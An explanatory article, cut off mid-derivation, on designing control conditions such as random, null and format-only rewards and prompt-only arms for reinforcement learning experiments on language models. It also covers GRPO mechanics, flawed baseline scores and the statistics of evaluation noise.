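# Designing control conditions for reinforcement learning experiments on language models

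## Reinforcement learning on language models and what a control condition is

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each of its outputs a numerical score, called a reward, and adjusting the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers apply it to language models after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and they usually judge the result by comparing test scores before and after. A control condition is a further training run that keeps the same procedure but leaves out one ingredient, to show how much of the improvement depended on it. The obvious ingredient to leave out is the information in the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained a mathematics model on randomly assigned rewards, and the model's score on a standard test still rose by 21.4 percentage points.

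### Policy, rollout and reward

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one token and appends it to the text. This makes the model a *policy*, a probability distribution over the possible responses to a prompt. A *rollout* is one response sampled from the policy during training, and the *reward* is the number assigned to that rollout. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a simplified case of the step-by-step decision problems that reinforcement learning generally deals with, because each token choice has a fully predictable effect (it only lengthens the text) and a verifiable reward is given for the whole response, not at intermediate steps.

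In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the reward. For a math problem, it extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer. For a programming problem, it runs tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a reward that gives equal weight to answering correctly and to placing the reasoning between designated tags. The correctness reward also depends on format, because the checker looks for the answer in a specified place, such as a box.

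A policy can be rewarded only for responses it samples. Clay and colleagues showed this with a toy task that rewarded a response only if it contained a certain film quotation. Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time before training. It made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned to produce the quotation reliably. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. (Partial credit for near misses can overcome this obstacle.) Much of what reinforcement learning does is therefore *elicitation*, getting a model to use an ability it already has rather than teaching it a new one.

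### One training step

Most of the relevant experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead compares each rollout's reward with those of other rollouts for the same prompt, so it doesn't need the second network. One GRPO step runs as follows.

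1. The training program draws a batch of prompts and keeps a copy of the current policy, the "old" policy.
2. For each prompt, the old policy generates a group of G rollouts.
3. The checker gives each rollout a reward.
4. The program converts the rewards in each group into advantages.
5. The optimiser changes the model's weights so that tokens in rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and tokens in rollouts with negative advantages less so. It may make several such updates before the policy generates new rollouts.

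DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions at every step.

The *advantage* of rollout i is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Take four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so the deviations are 0.75 and three times −0.25. Their squares add up to 0.75; dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.433. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. (This follows the convention of Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, who divide by G inside the square root. Dividing by G − 1 would give 1.5 and −0.5.)

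Several properties of the formula matter for designing controls. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, and adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change them. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. When most rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the exceptions get the largest advantages. One correct rollout in 16 gets an advantage of about 3.87, whereas with eight correct, each of them gets exactly 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists this property among GRPO's biases. The formula uses only the reward values, so if a coin toss had produced the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the advantages would be the same 1.73 and −0.58, and the optimiser would act on them just as strongly.

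Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. Write ρ for the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. The optimiser then tries to increase the average, over tokens and rollouts, of

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

where *clip* leaves ρ alone inside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and replaces it with the nearest endpoint outside. The rule comes from PPO, for which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, suggested ε = 0.2. With that setting, a token in a successful rollout gains from becoming more probable until its probability has grown by a fifth, say from 0.50 to 0.60. Beyond that point the objective is flat and the token contributes no further push. In an unsuccessful rollout the push downwards stops at 0.40. *Clipping* thus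 limits how far one batch of rollouts can move a token's probability. It is a limit on incentive and not a hard wall, because all tokens share the same weights and an update made for one can carry another past its bound. If a token has moved the wrong way, the minimum in the formula keeps the unclipped term, so the correction acts at full strength.

Clipping improved performance in Schulman and colleagues' experiments on seven simulated robotics tasks. With scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, training with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while training with neither clipping nor a substitute penalty averaged −0.39.

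GRPO usually also includes a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The strength of this penalty and the role of clipping vary a good deal between experiments, so two papers that both report using GRPO can describe rather different procedures. DeepSeekMath made a single update per batch of rollouts, so ρ was exactly 1 and clipping never applied. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 16 smaller updates on each large collection of rollouts, so the policy had already changed by the second update and clipping could apply. In the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 itself, ε was 10, which lets a token become eleven times as probable before the limit applies.

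### How papers report a score

The usual measure is *pass@1*, the probability that a single sampled response is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. One response per problem gives a rough estimate, so careful papers average over k responses to each problem, often writing the result as avg@k. *Pass@k* is instead the share of problems for which at least one of k responses is correct. If two of eight responses to a problem are correct, that problem scores 0.25 under avg@8 and 1 under pass@8.

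The gap between avg@8 and pass@8 can be very large. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), one evaluation of Qwen3-1.7B on a 30-problem test gave 43.8% for avg@8 and 76.7% for pass@8. Comparing a trained model's pass@8 with the base model's avg@8 could therefore show a gain of about 33 points even if training had changed nothing. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurring pattern in which papers allow the trained model more attempts than the base model.

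Three families of mathematics tests recur in these experiments:

- **MATH-500** has 500 problems from MATH, a collection of 12,500 high-school competition problems in seven subjects that *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) introduced. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes how the smaller set arose: its researchers moved 4,500 of the original test problems into their training data and kept 500, picked uniformly at random, for testing.
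- **AMC** stands for the American Mathematics Competitions, and two different test sets go by the name. *AIMO Validation AMC* contains 83 problems from the 2022 and 2023 AMC 12 papers, which its makers reworded from multiple choice so that each has an integer answer. The other set, which *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes, has 40 problems from 2023 only.
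- **AIME** is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The MAA, the association that runs it, describes a three-hour paper of 15 questions, much harder than the AMC, with integer answers from 0 to 999. There are two papers a year, so "AIME 2024" or "AIME 2025" means 30 problems. The 2025 papers took place on 6 and 12 February of that year, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents.

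A benchmark's size matters when reading a result. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) note in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points on a 30-problem AIME set and by 2.5 points on the 40-problem AMC set. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, it raises the score by 0.2 points.

### Arms, treatments and placebos

An *arm* is one condition of an experiment, run with one or more random seeds (a seed is the number that fixes a program's random draws). The *treatment* is what the experiment tests. In most of these experiments, it is a *ground-truth reward*, a reward for the correct answer. A *placebo reward* keeps the training procedure but removes the information whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. A *matched control* is an arm that differs from the treatment arm only in lacking that information. It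 has the same starting weights, prompts, number of rollouts, learning rate, ε, number of steps and final test.

The vocabulary comes from medicine. In a placebo-controlled drug trial, one group takes the drug and another takes a pill that looks the same but lacks the active ingredient. According to the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the second group is there to separate outcomes caused by the treatment from outcomes with other causes, such as the natural course of the disease or the patients' expectations. Under this guidance, the groups should be alike in everything that could influence the outcome, apart from the treatment. The guidance also lists a no-treatment control, in which patients take nothing. The untrained model corresponds to that group, so comparing test scores before and after training is like running a trial with a no-treatment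 control and no placebo.

Control conditions in reinforcement learning differ from those in medicine in two ways. A dummy pill is supposed to be chemically inert, but a random reward produces non-zero advantages and changes the model's weights, so it is more like a pill with the drug's side effects but not its active ingredient. Medical trials assign patients to groups at random because patients differ from one another, whereas all arms of a training experiment can start from identical weights. A training run corresponds to a patient, so an experiment with one run per arm is like a trial with one patient in each group.

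Research on language models already had a precedent for this kind of control. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property such as part of speech from a model's internal activations. They retrained the probes on labels assigned to words at random. One type of probe scored 97.3% on the real labels and 92.8% on the random ones, while a simpler linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes were nearly equally accurate on the real labels even though the first was much better at memorising.

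### Where a gain can come from

When a model scores higher after training with a ground-truth reward, at least seven factors could have contributed, and each needs its own comparison.

| Source of the gain | How it raises the score | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the reward | The policy shifts towards responses that the checker marked correct | Ground-truth reward against a matched placebo reward |
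| Side effects of the optimiser | Updates change the policy in a useful direction whatever the reward | Random reward against the same random reward with the suspected component, such as clipping, switched off |
| Learned format | The checker finds answers that it used to miss | Ground-truth reward against a reward for format alone |
| Elicitation that a prompt could also achieve | An existing ability appears without special instructions | Trained model against the untrained model with the best available prompt |
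| Contamination | The model reproduces test answers from its earlier training data | The same arms on problems published after that data was collected |
| Evaluation noise | One test happens to draw lucky responses | Repeated tests of one fixed model |
| Training-seed variance | One run happens to go well | Several runs per arm that differ only in their seed |

These sources overlap, so an experimenter cannot add up their separate contributions to get the total gain. For instance, random updates might bring out memorised answers, in which case the gain comes from both the optimiser and contamination. The overlap also limits what an experimenter can conclude from comparing a placebo arm with the untrained model. If the placebo arm scores higher, the information in the reward was not necessary for that part of the gain, but any of the other sources in the table could have contributed to it.

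The format a model learns can include the habit of answering at all, as well as the use of boxes and tags. On a set of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 left 81. Accuracy on the questions both models attempted also rose, from 27.5% to 34.6%, so the habit of answering does not explain the whole difference between them. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, reasoning training reduced the number of unanswered questions from 1,136 to 103, but accuracy on the questions attempted both before and after training fell from 12.5% to 10.0%.

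Elicitation is a difficult case because it does change the model's behaviour, often usefully, but people dispute whether the reward taught the model anything. One test is whether a good prompt can produce the same improvement. Another is to train the model with random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) does this to measure how much performance a model can reach without any feedback on correctness.

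Explaining a single gain may require several controls. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found that agents improved when their training included an auxiliary text-prediction task, and it tested each rival explanation in a separate arm. Doubling the optimiser's passes over the data without the extra task produced no gain, which counts against extra computation as the cause. Adding random noise of matched size to the updates produced no gain either. Predicting meaningless words, however, preserved most of the improvement, so the improvement can hardly have depended on the content of the predicted text.

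The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* reports three evaluations of the same untrained Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024 that differed only in the evaluation seed. The averages over eight responses were 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9%. Sampling more responses per problem would shrink that spread but would not address training-seed variance, because all the responses from one trained model come from the same training run.

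## Measuring the untrained model and the noise of the test

A gain is the trained model's score minus the untrained model's score, so an error in the untrained model's score makes the gain wrong too. If the test setup understates what the untrained model can do, training that only adapts the model to the setup will look like progress in mathematics, whatever the reward was. Even a well-chosen setup leaves some noise, and an experimenter needs to know how much before interpreting a difference of a few points.

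### Starting scores that were too low

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, checked the starting scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. They compared each score with the one given for the same model in Qwen's official releases or in the standardised evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The seven papers included the random-reward study by Shao and colleagues, a paper on training with a single example, and three papers that reward a model for its own confidence. Most reported starting scores well below the outside figures. In quite a few cases, the model's score after training was lower than the outside figure for the same model before training.

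For the Shao study the discrepancy looks like this on MATH-500, with the standardised scores from Hochlehnert and colleagues:

| Untrained model | Starting score in the random-reward study (%) | Standardised score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 51.7 | 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 64.6 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

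The share of the ground-truth gain that a placebo reward reproduces depends heavily on the untrained model's starting score. In the version of the experiment that Chandak and colleagues examined, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 28.8 points from ground-truth rewards, 21.4 from random rewards and 16.4 from a format-only reward, for final scores of 78.2%, 70.8% and 65.8%. If the starting score is 49.4%, random rewards delivered about three quarters of the ground-truth gain. If it is 64.3%, they delivered 6.5 of 13.9 points, a little under half, and the format-only reward added only 1.5 points. The 7.4-point gap between the ground-truth and random arms is the same in both calculations because the untrained score cancels out, which is one advantage of including a placebo arm.

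Chandak and colleagues suspect five causes: the prompt, the program that extracts the answer, the sampling temperature, the limit on response length, and the absence of worked examples. They had to infer the cause in each paper from whatever settings that paper reported. All five can plausibly make an untrained model lose points that training then restores.

A model's measured accuracy depends partly on the prompt. Developers tune chat models on text formatted with a chat template, which puts special markers around each turn. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models with a mathematics prompt inside the template, with the template alone, and with the bare question, and found that instruction-tuned models lost accuracy without the template. Base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without one, so no single prompt is fair to every model.

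Temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At zero, it always picks the most probable token. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 across nine models, and a single model's accuracy changed by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens, changed accuracy by up to 8 points. A tight limit on response length cuts off long solutions before the answer appears. The models they surveyed had evaluation limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

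Few-shot prompting, which places worked examples before the question, matters mostly for base models, because they have had little training in following instructions and can learn the expected answer format from the examples. Qwen's official figures use such examples and the standardised figures do not, so it is not entirely fair to compare the official figures with the score of a trained model tested without examples. Chandak and colleagues concede this, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat an intervention that requires no training.

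### Does a better test lift every score equally?

In the online discussion of the post, a reader objected that the numbers would look the same if a better harness (the software that poses the questions and grades the answers) added a flat 15 points to every score, both before and after training. In that case, the original gains would still be valid. Testing this would require running the untrained and trained weights through the same harness.

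The authors agreed that this would be the ideal test but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released their trained weights. They also cited two other papers that reported about 64% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. They said their main point was narrower, that if changing the inference settings can raise accuracy, it is unclear whether reinforcement learning improved the model's reasoning. The two sides agreed that the seven papers had given insufficient evidence for their claims, though nobody had shown the claims to be false.

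A flat 15-point shift is hard to believe, though, because it would lift the ground-truth arm from 78.2% to about 93%, while Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model scores 82.9% in the standardised evaluation. One model's score in the table above also hardly changed between harnesses.

The choice of grader can also change the measured gap between two models. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) measured pass@20 on MATH-500 with a standard grader and with Math-Verify, a more tolerant program that checks whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent. With the standard grader, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 88.8% and the instruction-tuned version 78.0%. With Math-Verify, the base score fell to 85.2% and the instruction-tuned score rose to 84.4%, which shrank the gap from 10.8 points to 0.8. For Kimi-K2, a gap of 0.4 points changed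 sign. The paper compared base models with instruction-tuned ones, not models before and after reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning also changes how a model writes its answers.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran trained and untrained weights through the same harness, for models whose developers had released them, and the results were mixed. Three published recipes for reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised its MATH-500 score from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, gains far too large to attribute to noise in the test. Gains on top of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, mostly disappeared. For example, Open-RS3 scored 29.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for its starting model. Its developers had reported 46.7%, while Tu and colleagues got 30.9% in a separate standardised test.

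The trained model's score can be wrong as well as the untrained model's, and in either direction. When Tu and colleagues retested other checkpoints, STILL-3 fell from a reported 39.3% to 31.5% on AIME 2024, while Polaris-7B rose from a reported 89.0% to 93.6% on AMC 2023. Some of the reported figures used different metrics or sampling settings, so these discrepancies have several causes.

### A prompt can be a control arm

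The Spurious Rewards team, which ran the random-reward study, later found that they could raise the score without any training. They put LaTeX placeholder text, meaningless filler used to preview a page layout, before each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher with this text than with Qwen's default prompt. The filler also beat the other prompts they tried, including the one from Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation.

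This is close to the 21.4 points gained from training on random rewards, although the two gains may not start from the same score. Adding a more sensible prompt, "Let's solve this using Python", also raised scores, by 15.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 24.2 for the 1.5B version. It made other models worse. In Shao and colleagues' tests, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct dropped from 36.8% to 8.2%.

*Spurious Prompts* (2026) suggests that this effect is not limited to one family of mathematics models. The paper describes a search for prompts unrelated to the task, tested on seven benchmarks with four models from three families, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. These irrelevant prompts often matched or beat standard prompts and prompts that an optimiser had tailored to the task. They could also make a model behave oddly, such as by repeatedly choosing the first answer option. Because the prompts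 were found by a deliberate search, the results show what the best irrelevant prompts can do but are little evidence of how a typical one performs.

An experiment on reinforcement learning needs a *prompt-only arm*, which uses the untrained weights with the best prompt that a reasonable search can find. If this arm matches the trained model, elicitation is enough to explain the gain. The search has to use questions that are not in the final test, because if someone tries fifty prompts on the test itself and keeps the best one, its score will be partly luck. The trained arms should get a prompt search of the same size, or the comparison will favour the untrained model.

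### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model answers a randomly chosen question correctly with probability p, and let X be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of X is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from p, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)(0-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

A test with N independently drawn questions reports the mean of N such values. The variance of a mean is the variance of one value divided by N, and the standard error is its square root:

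$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For a model that scores 70% on MATH-500, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.020, or about 2 points. For a model that scores 30% on a 30-question AIME set, it is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) ≈ 0.084, or about 8 points. A conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the AIME result is 30% plus or minus about 16 points.

The difference between two scores is noisier than either score alone. If the two measurements are independent, their variances add, so with roughly equal standard errors, the standard error of the difference is about √2 times as large. A gain would then have to exceed about 5.7 points on MATH-500, or about 23 points on AIME, to clear the usual threshold for statistical significance. Many published gains fall below these thresholds. There are two ways to detect much smaller gains.

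### Averaging over responses

The formula lumps together two kinds of luck. A model may happen to sample a good response to a question, and the test may happen to contain questions that suit the model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these *prediction noise* and *data noise*. If the model solves question i with probability pᵢ, and the experimenter averages K responses to each question, the squared standard error is

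$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathrm{mean}\big(p_i(1-p_i)\big)}{K}\right)$$

The first term is data noise, which depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. Only the second term shrinks as K grows.

Imagine an AIME set on which a model solves half of the questions 60% of the time and the rest never, for an average of 30%. The variance of the pᵢ is 0.09 and the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.12. They add up to 0.21, as they must, since that is 0.3 × 0.7. In percentage points:

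| Responses per question | Prediction noise | Data noise | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 32 | 1.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

Sampling ten responses per question instead of one is well worth it. Increasing the number to 32 barely changes the total noise, because the remaining noise comes from having only 30 questions.

Whether data noise matters depends on the claim. For a claim about just these 30 questions, only prediction noise matters. Most papers make claims about mathematical ability, so the choice of questions also matters. Data noise is easy to overlook because repeating the test with the same questions doesn't reveal it. Wang therefore criticises papers that use the spread between repeated runs as their error bar. Two smooth, clearly separated training curves have the same weakness, since every point on them comes from the same questions.

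### Comparing two models question by question

Data noise largely cancels when two models answer the same questions and the experimenter analyses the differences. A hard question is usually hard for both. In symbols, for models A and B,

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

and the covariance is large when the models succeed and fail on the same questions.

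Suppose a trained model and an untrained model each answer the 500 questions of MATH-500 once. Both get 320 right and both get 120 wrong. The trained model alone solves 40 and the untrained model alone solves 20, so the scores are 72% and 68%. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.9 points for the difference, which puts the 4-point gain only 1.4 standard errors from zero. A paired calculation uses the difference between the two models on each question, which is +1, −1 or 0. The mean difference is 0.04 and the variance is 60/500 − 0.04² = 0.118, so the standard error is √(0.118/500), or 1.5 points, and the gain is 2.6 standard errors from zero. The experimenter can do the paired calculation only after keeping both models' results for every question.

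Wang calculates the effect of pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. An unpaired comparison with one response per problem can detect a difference of about 11 points at the conventional threshold. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The benefit should be even greater for the arms of a training experiment, which share a starting point, so the same questions tend to be hard for all of them. Wang compared two training runs from one checkpoint on 500 software-repair tasks. Data noise in the paired difference was about a sixth of the prediction noise. The difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors from zero with one response per task, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints.

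A small standard error of this kind shows only that two particular sets of weights differ. Attributing the difference to the reward takes repeated training runs.

### What repeated tests have shown

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much scores vary when only the random seed of the evaluation changes. They tested nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. The models had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and most had been trained by reinforcement learning or on a stronger model's written solutions. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, with the most variation on the two small tests, AIME and AMC.

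The upper end of that range, 15 points, is probably the difference between a good run and a bad one rather than a standard deviation, which can be at most 0.5/√30, or 9.1 points, between runs with 30 independently sampled answers. The results table in the same paper has more typical values: 4.8 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on AIME 2024, and 0.3 on MATH-500. Both are smaller than the 8.3 and 1.6 points given by the formula √(p(1 − p)/N), as expected, because repeating a test measures only prediction noise.

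Hochlehnert and colleagues also examined how averaging several runs reduces the noise. On AIME 2024, the noise was still large with two runs and much smaller with ten, and they recommend at least ten runs for tests of this size. With a standard deviation of 4.8 points per run, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

They then tested the same models on five computing clusters with different graphics processors. On AIME 2024, scores differed by up to 8 points for an OpenRS model and up to 6 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Part of this difference is chance. If each cluster's score is the average of ten runs, and individual runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the best and worst of five clusters will typically be about 4 points apart even if the hardware has no effect. The evidence that the choice of evaluation software matters is weaker. Two packages both gave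 one model 26.6%, while another model got 22.2% with one package and 17.7% with the other. With only three seeds each, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

### Rounding errors and "deterministic" decoding

In theory, an experimenter could avoid prediction noise altogether by using *greedy decoding*, which means setting the temperature to zero so that the software always picks the most probable token and gives the same response every time.

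Even when a language model always picks the most likely token, it often gives different responses to the same question on different setups. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order changes with the number of processors and how many questions they handle at once. Most language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format with only seven bits for the significant digits. When the two leading tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can swap them. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show a case in which "know" led "have" by 49.8% to 43.9% on one setup, while "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point on another. The two responses differed from that token onward.

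Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations: two types of processor, two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, the standard deviation of the AIME 2024 score across configurations was 9.15 points. On MATH-500 it was about 1 point, although responses diverged on more than 90% of the questions. In FP32, a 32-bit format, the standard deviation on AIME was zero and only 2.2% of the MATH-500 responses diverged. Scores varied less for models that write short answers, presumably because short answers leave fewer chances for a near-tie. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, had a standard deviation of 1.7 points on AIME in BF16.

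A single greedy run in BF16 looks exact but is roughly as noisy as a single sampled run. If an experimenter tests the untrained model on one machine and the trained model on another, the difference in hardware alone could produce an apparent gain of several points.

Yuan and colleagues found smaller differences when they sampled responses and averaged them. With 16 responses per question, the same model's AIME score varied across six configurations with a standard deviation of 1.7 points in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. With 64 responses, the figures were 0.4 and 0.7. They attribute most of this variation to numerical error, but sampling noise alone would produce figures of about this size, and at 64 responses the scores varied more in FP32, the more precise format. Rounding therefore probably adds little once enough responses are averaged. They sensibly recommend sampling several responses and reporting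 the mean with error bars, or using FP32 if only one greedy run is feasible. They also offer a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, using 34% less memory than full FP32.

### Choosing tests and checkpoints

Some benchmarks distinguish models better than others, and not only because they are larger. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, define *signal* as the largest difference in score between any two models in a comparable group, and *noise* as the standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints of one training run, each divided by the mean score. They measured how often a ranking of small models trained on different data predicted the ranking of larger ones. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this success rate well, but their ratio correlated with it at 0.79.

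Heineman and colleagues studied pre-training, so their numbers may not carry over to reinforcement learning, but their warning about checkpoints probably does. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged over 1.7 points. Many papers test a trained model at intervals and report the best result. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average. The untrained model has only one checkpoint, so its score isn't inflated in this way. Averaging scores over the final checkpoints avoids the problem, and Heineman and colleagues found that it also improved predictions.

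*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) shows that a careful setup is practical. It tests every model with one frozen harness, samples 32 responses per question, and chooses settings such as the learning rate on separate questions. Its error bars come from a paired bootstrap, which resamples the questions with replacement 10,000 times, recalculates the difference between two models each time, and reports the spread. The limit of 4,608 tokens per response is a possible minor weakness. It is the same for every arm, but if one kind of training shortens the responses, that arm will have fewer answers cut off.

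### Fixing the test before training begins

The following procedure puts these findings in a workable order.

1. Choose the tests and calculate the smallest difference each can detect with the planned number of responses. A 30-question test can support a larger one but should rarely carry a claim alone. Include at least one test that the model cannot have memorised.
2. Set aside development questions that appear in none of the tests. Use them to find the best prompt, temperature and worked examples for the untrained model, and write down how many combinations you tried. The trained arms will later get the same number.
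3. Raise the token limit until hardly any responses hit it. Read a few dozen responses that the grader marked wrong, and regrade the whole set with a second grader. If the two disagree by more than a point or so, find out why.
4. Compare the untrained score with official and standardised figures for the same model and the same test. Explain any gap larger than the noise before going on.
5. Freeze the harness: prompts, grader, software versions, numerical precision, type and number of processors, and batch size. Run every arm on it, including the untrained model.
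6. Test the untrained model twice with different seeds and analyse the two results as if they were separate arms. A clear "gain" here means that something in the pipeline is wrong.
7. Decide which checkpoints to test and how to compare them, question by question, and save every response. Tu and colleagues also ask for a curve of accuracy against the number of attempts, with the same attempts for the trained and untrained models.

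## Choosing placebo rewards and matching them to the real one

Once the test is fixed, the experimenter can choose the reward for the placebo arm. In the GRPO step, the placebo reward replaces the real one after the checker grades the rollouts and before the program turns rewards into advantages. The checker should still run in every arm to log accuracy during training, but in a placebo arm its grades go only to the log. The placebo's random draws need their own random number generator so that they don't change the order of the prompts.

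### A constant reward

A *null reward* gives every rollout the same number, so each reward equals its group's average and the group's standard deviation is zero. The advantage formula then gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual convention of setting the advantage to zero in such groups. Other programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation, which gives the same result. When Shao and colleagues set the probability of a reward to zero, every gradient was zero and the model did not change.

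Some programs treat tied groups differently. The program in *PertReason* (2026), a cell biology project, gives all rollouts in a tied group an advantage of +1 if their average reward is above 0.5 and −1 otherwise, so a constant reward of 1 would make every sampled response more probable. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes experiments that subtract a fixed 0 or 1 instead of the group's mean. Subtracting 0 from a constant reward of 1 leaves a difference of 1 for every rollout. Printing the advantages of one tied group is a useful check before relying on a null arm.

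Even when all advantages are zero, other parts of the training procedure can move the weights:

- **Weight decay** shrinks every trainable weight slightly at each step. The effect is usually tiny. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a decay coefficient of 0.01, a thousand steps shrink a weight by about 0.001%.
- **An entropy bonus** favours policies that spread their probability over more tokens, so it pushes from the first step.
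- **A KL penalty** discourages distance from the reference model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A common version, which *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) uses, averages eᵘ − u − 1 over tokens, where u is the logarithm of the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. If the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference, u is zero and so is the slope, eᵘ − 1. The penalty then does nothing until something else has moved the policy.

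The term in *Probe with Participation Trophies* instead uses the plain log-ratio, whose gradient is nonzero at the start and lowers the probability of the tokens the policy has just sampled. A null arm with this term would keep training.

The null arm tests whether the training procedure changes the model even without any reward. It is also an easy way to check the software, because a model trained in this arm should normally score the same as the untrained model.

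### Coin tosses and the no-information theorem

A random reward is set by a separate coin toss for each rollout. This removes every link between reward and response, including links to format and length, but keeps the sampling, the non-zero advantages, the clipping and the optimiser. The control tests whether updates in arbitrary directions are enough to raise the score.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* proves that such a reward carries no information about correctness. Write R for a rollout's reward, C for its correctness, X for the prompt and H for everything that happened earlier in training. If each R is an independent coin toss, then

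$$I(R; C \mid H, X) = 0$$

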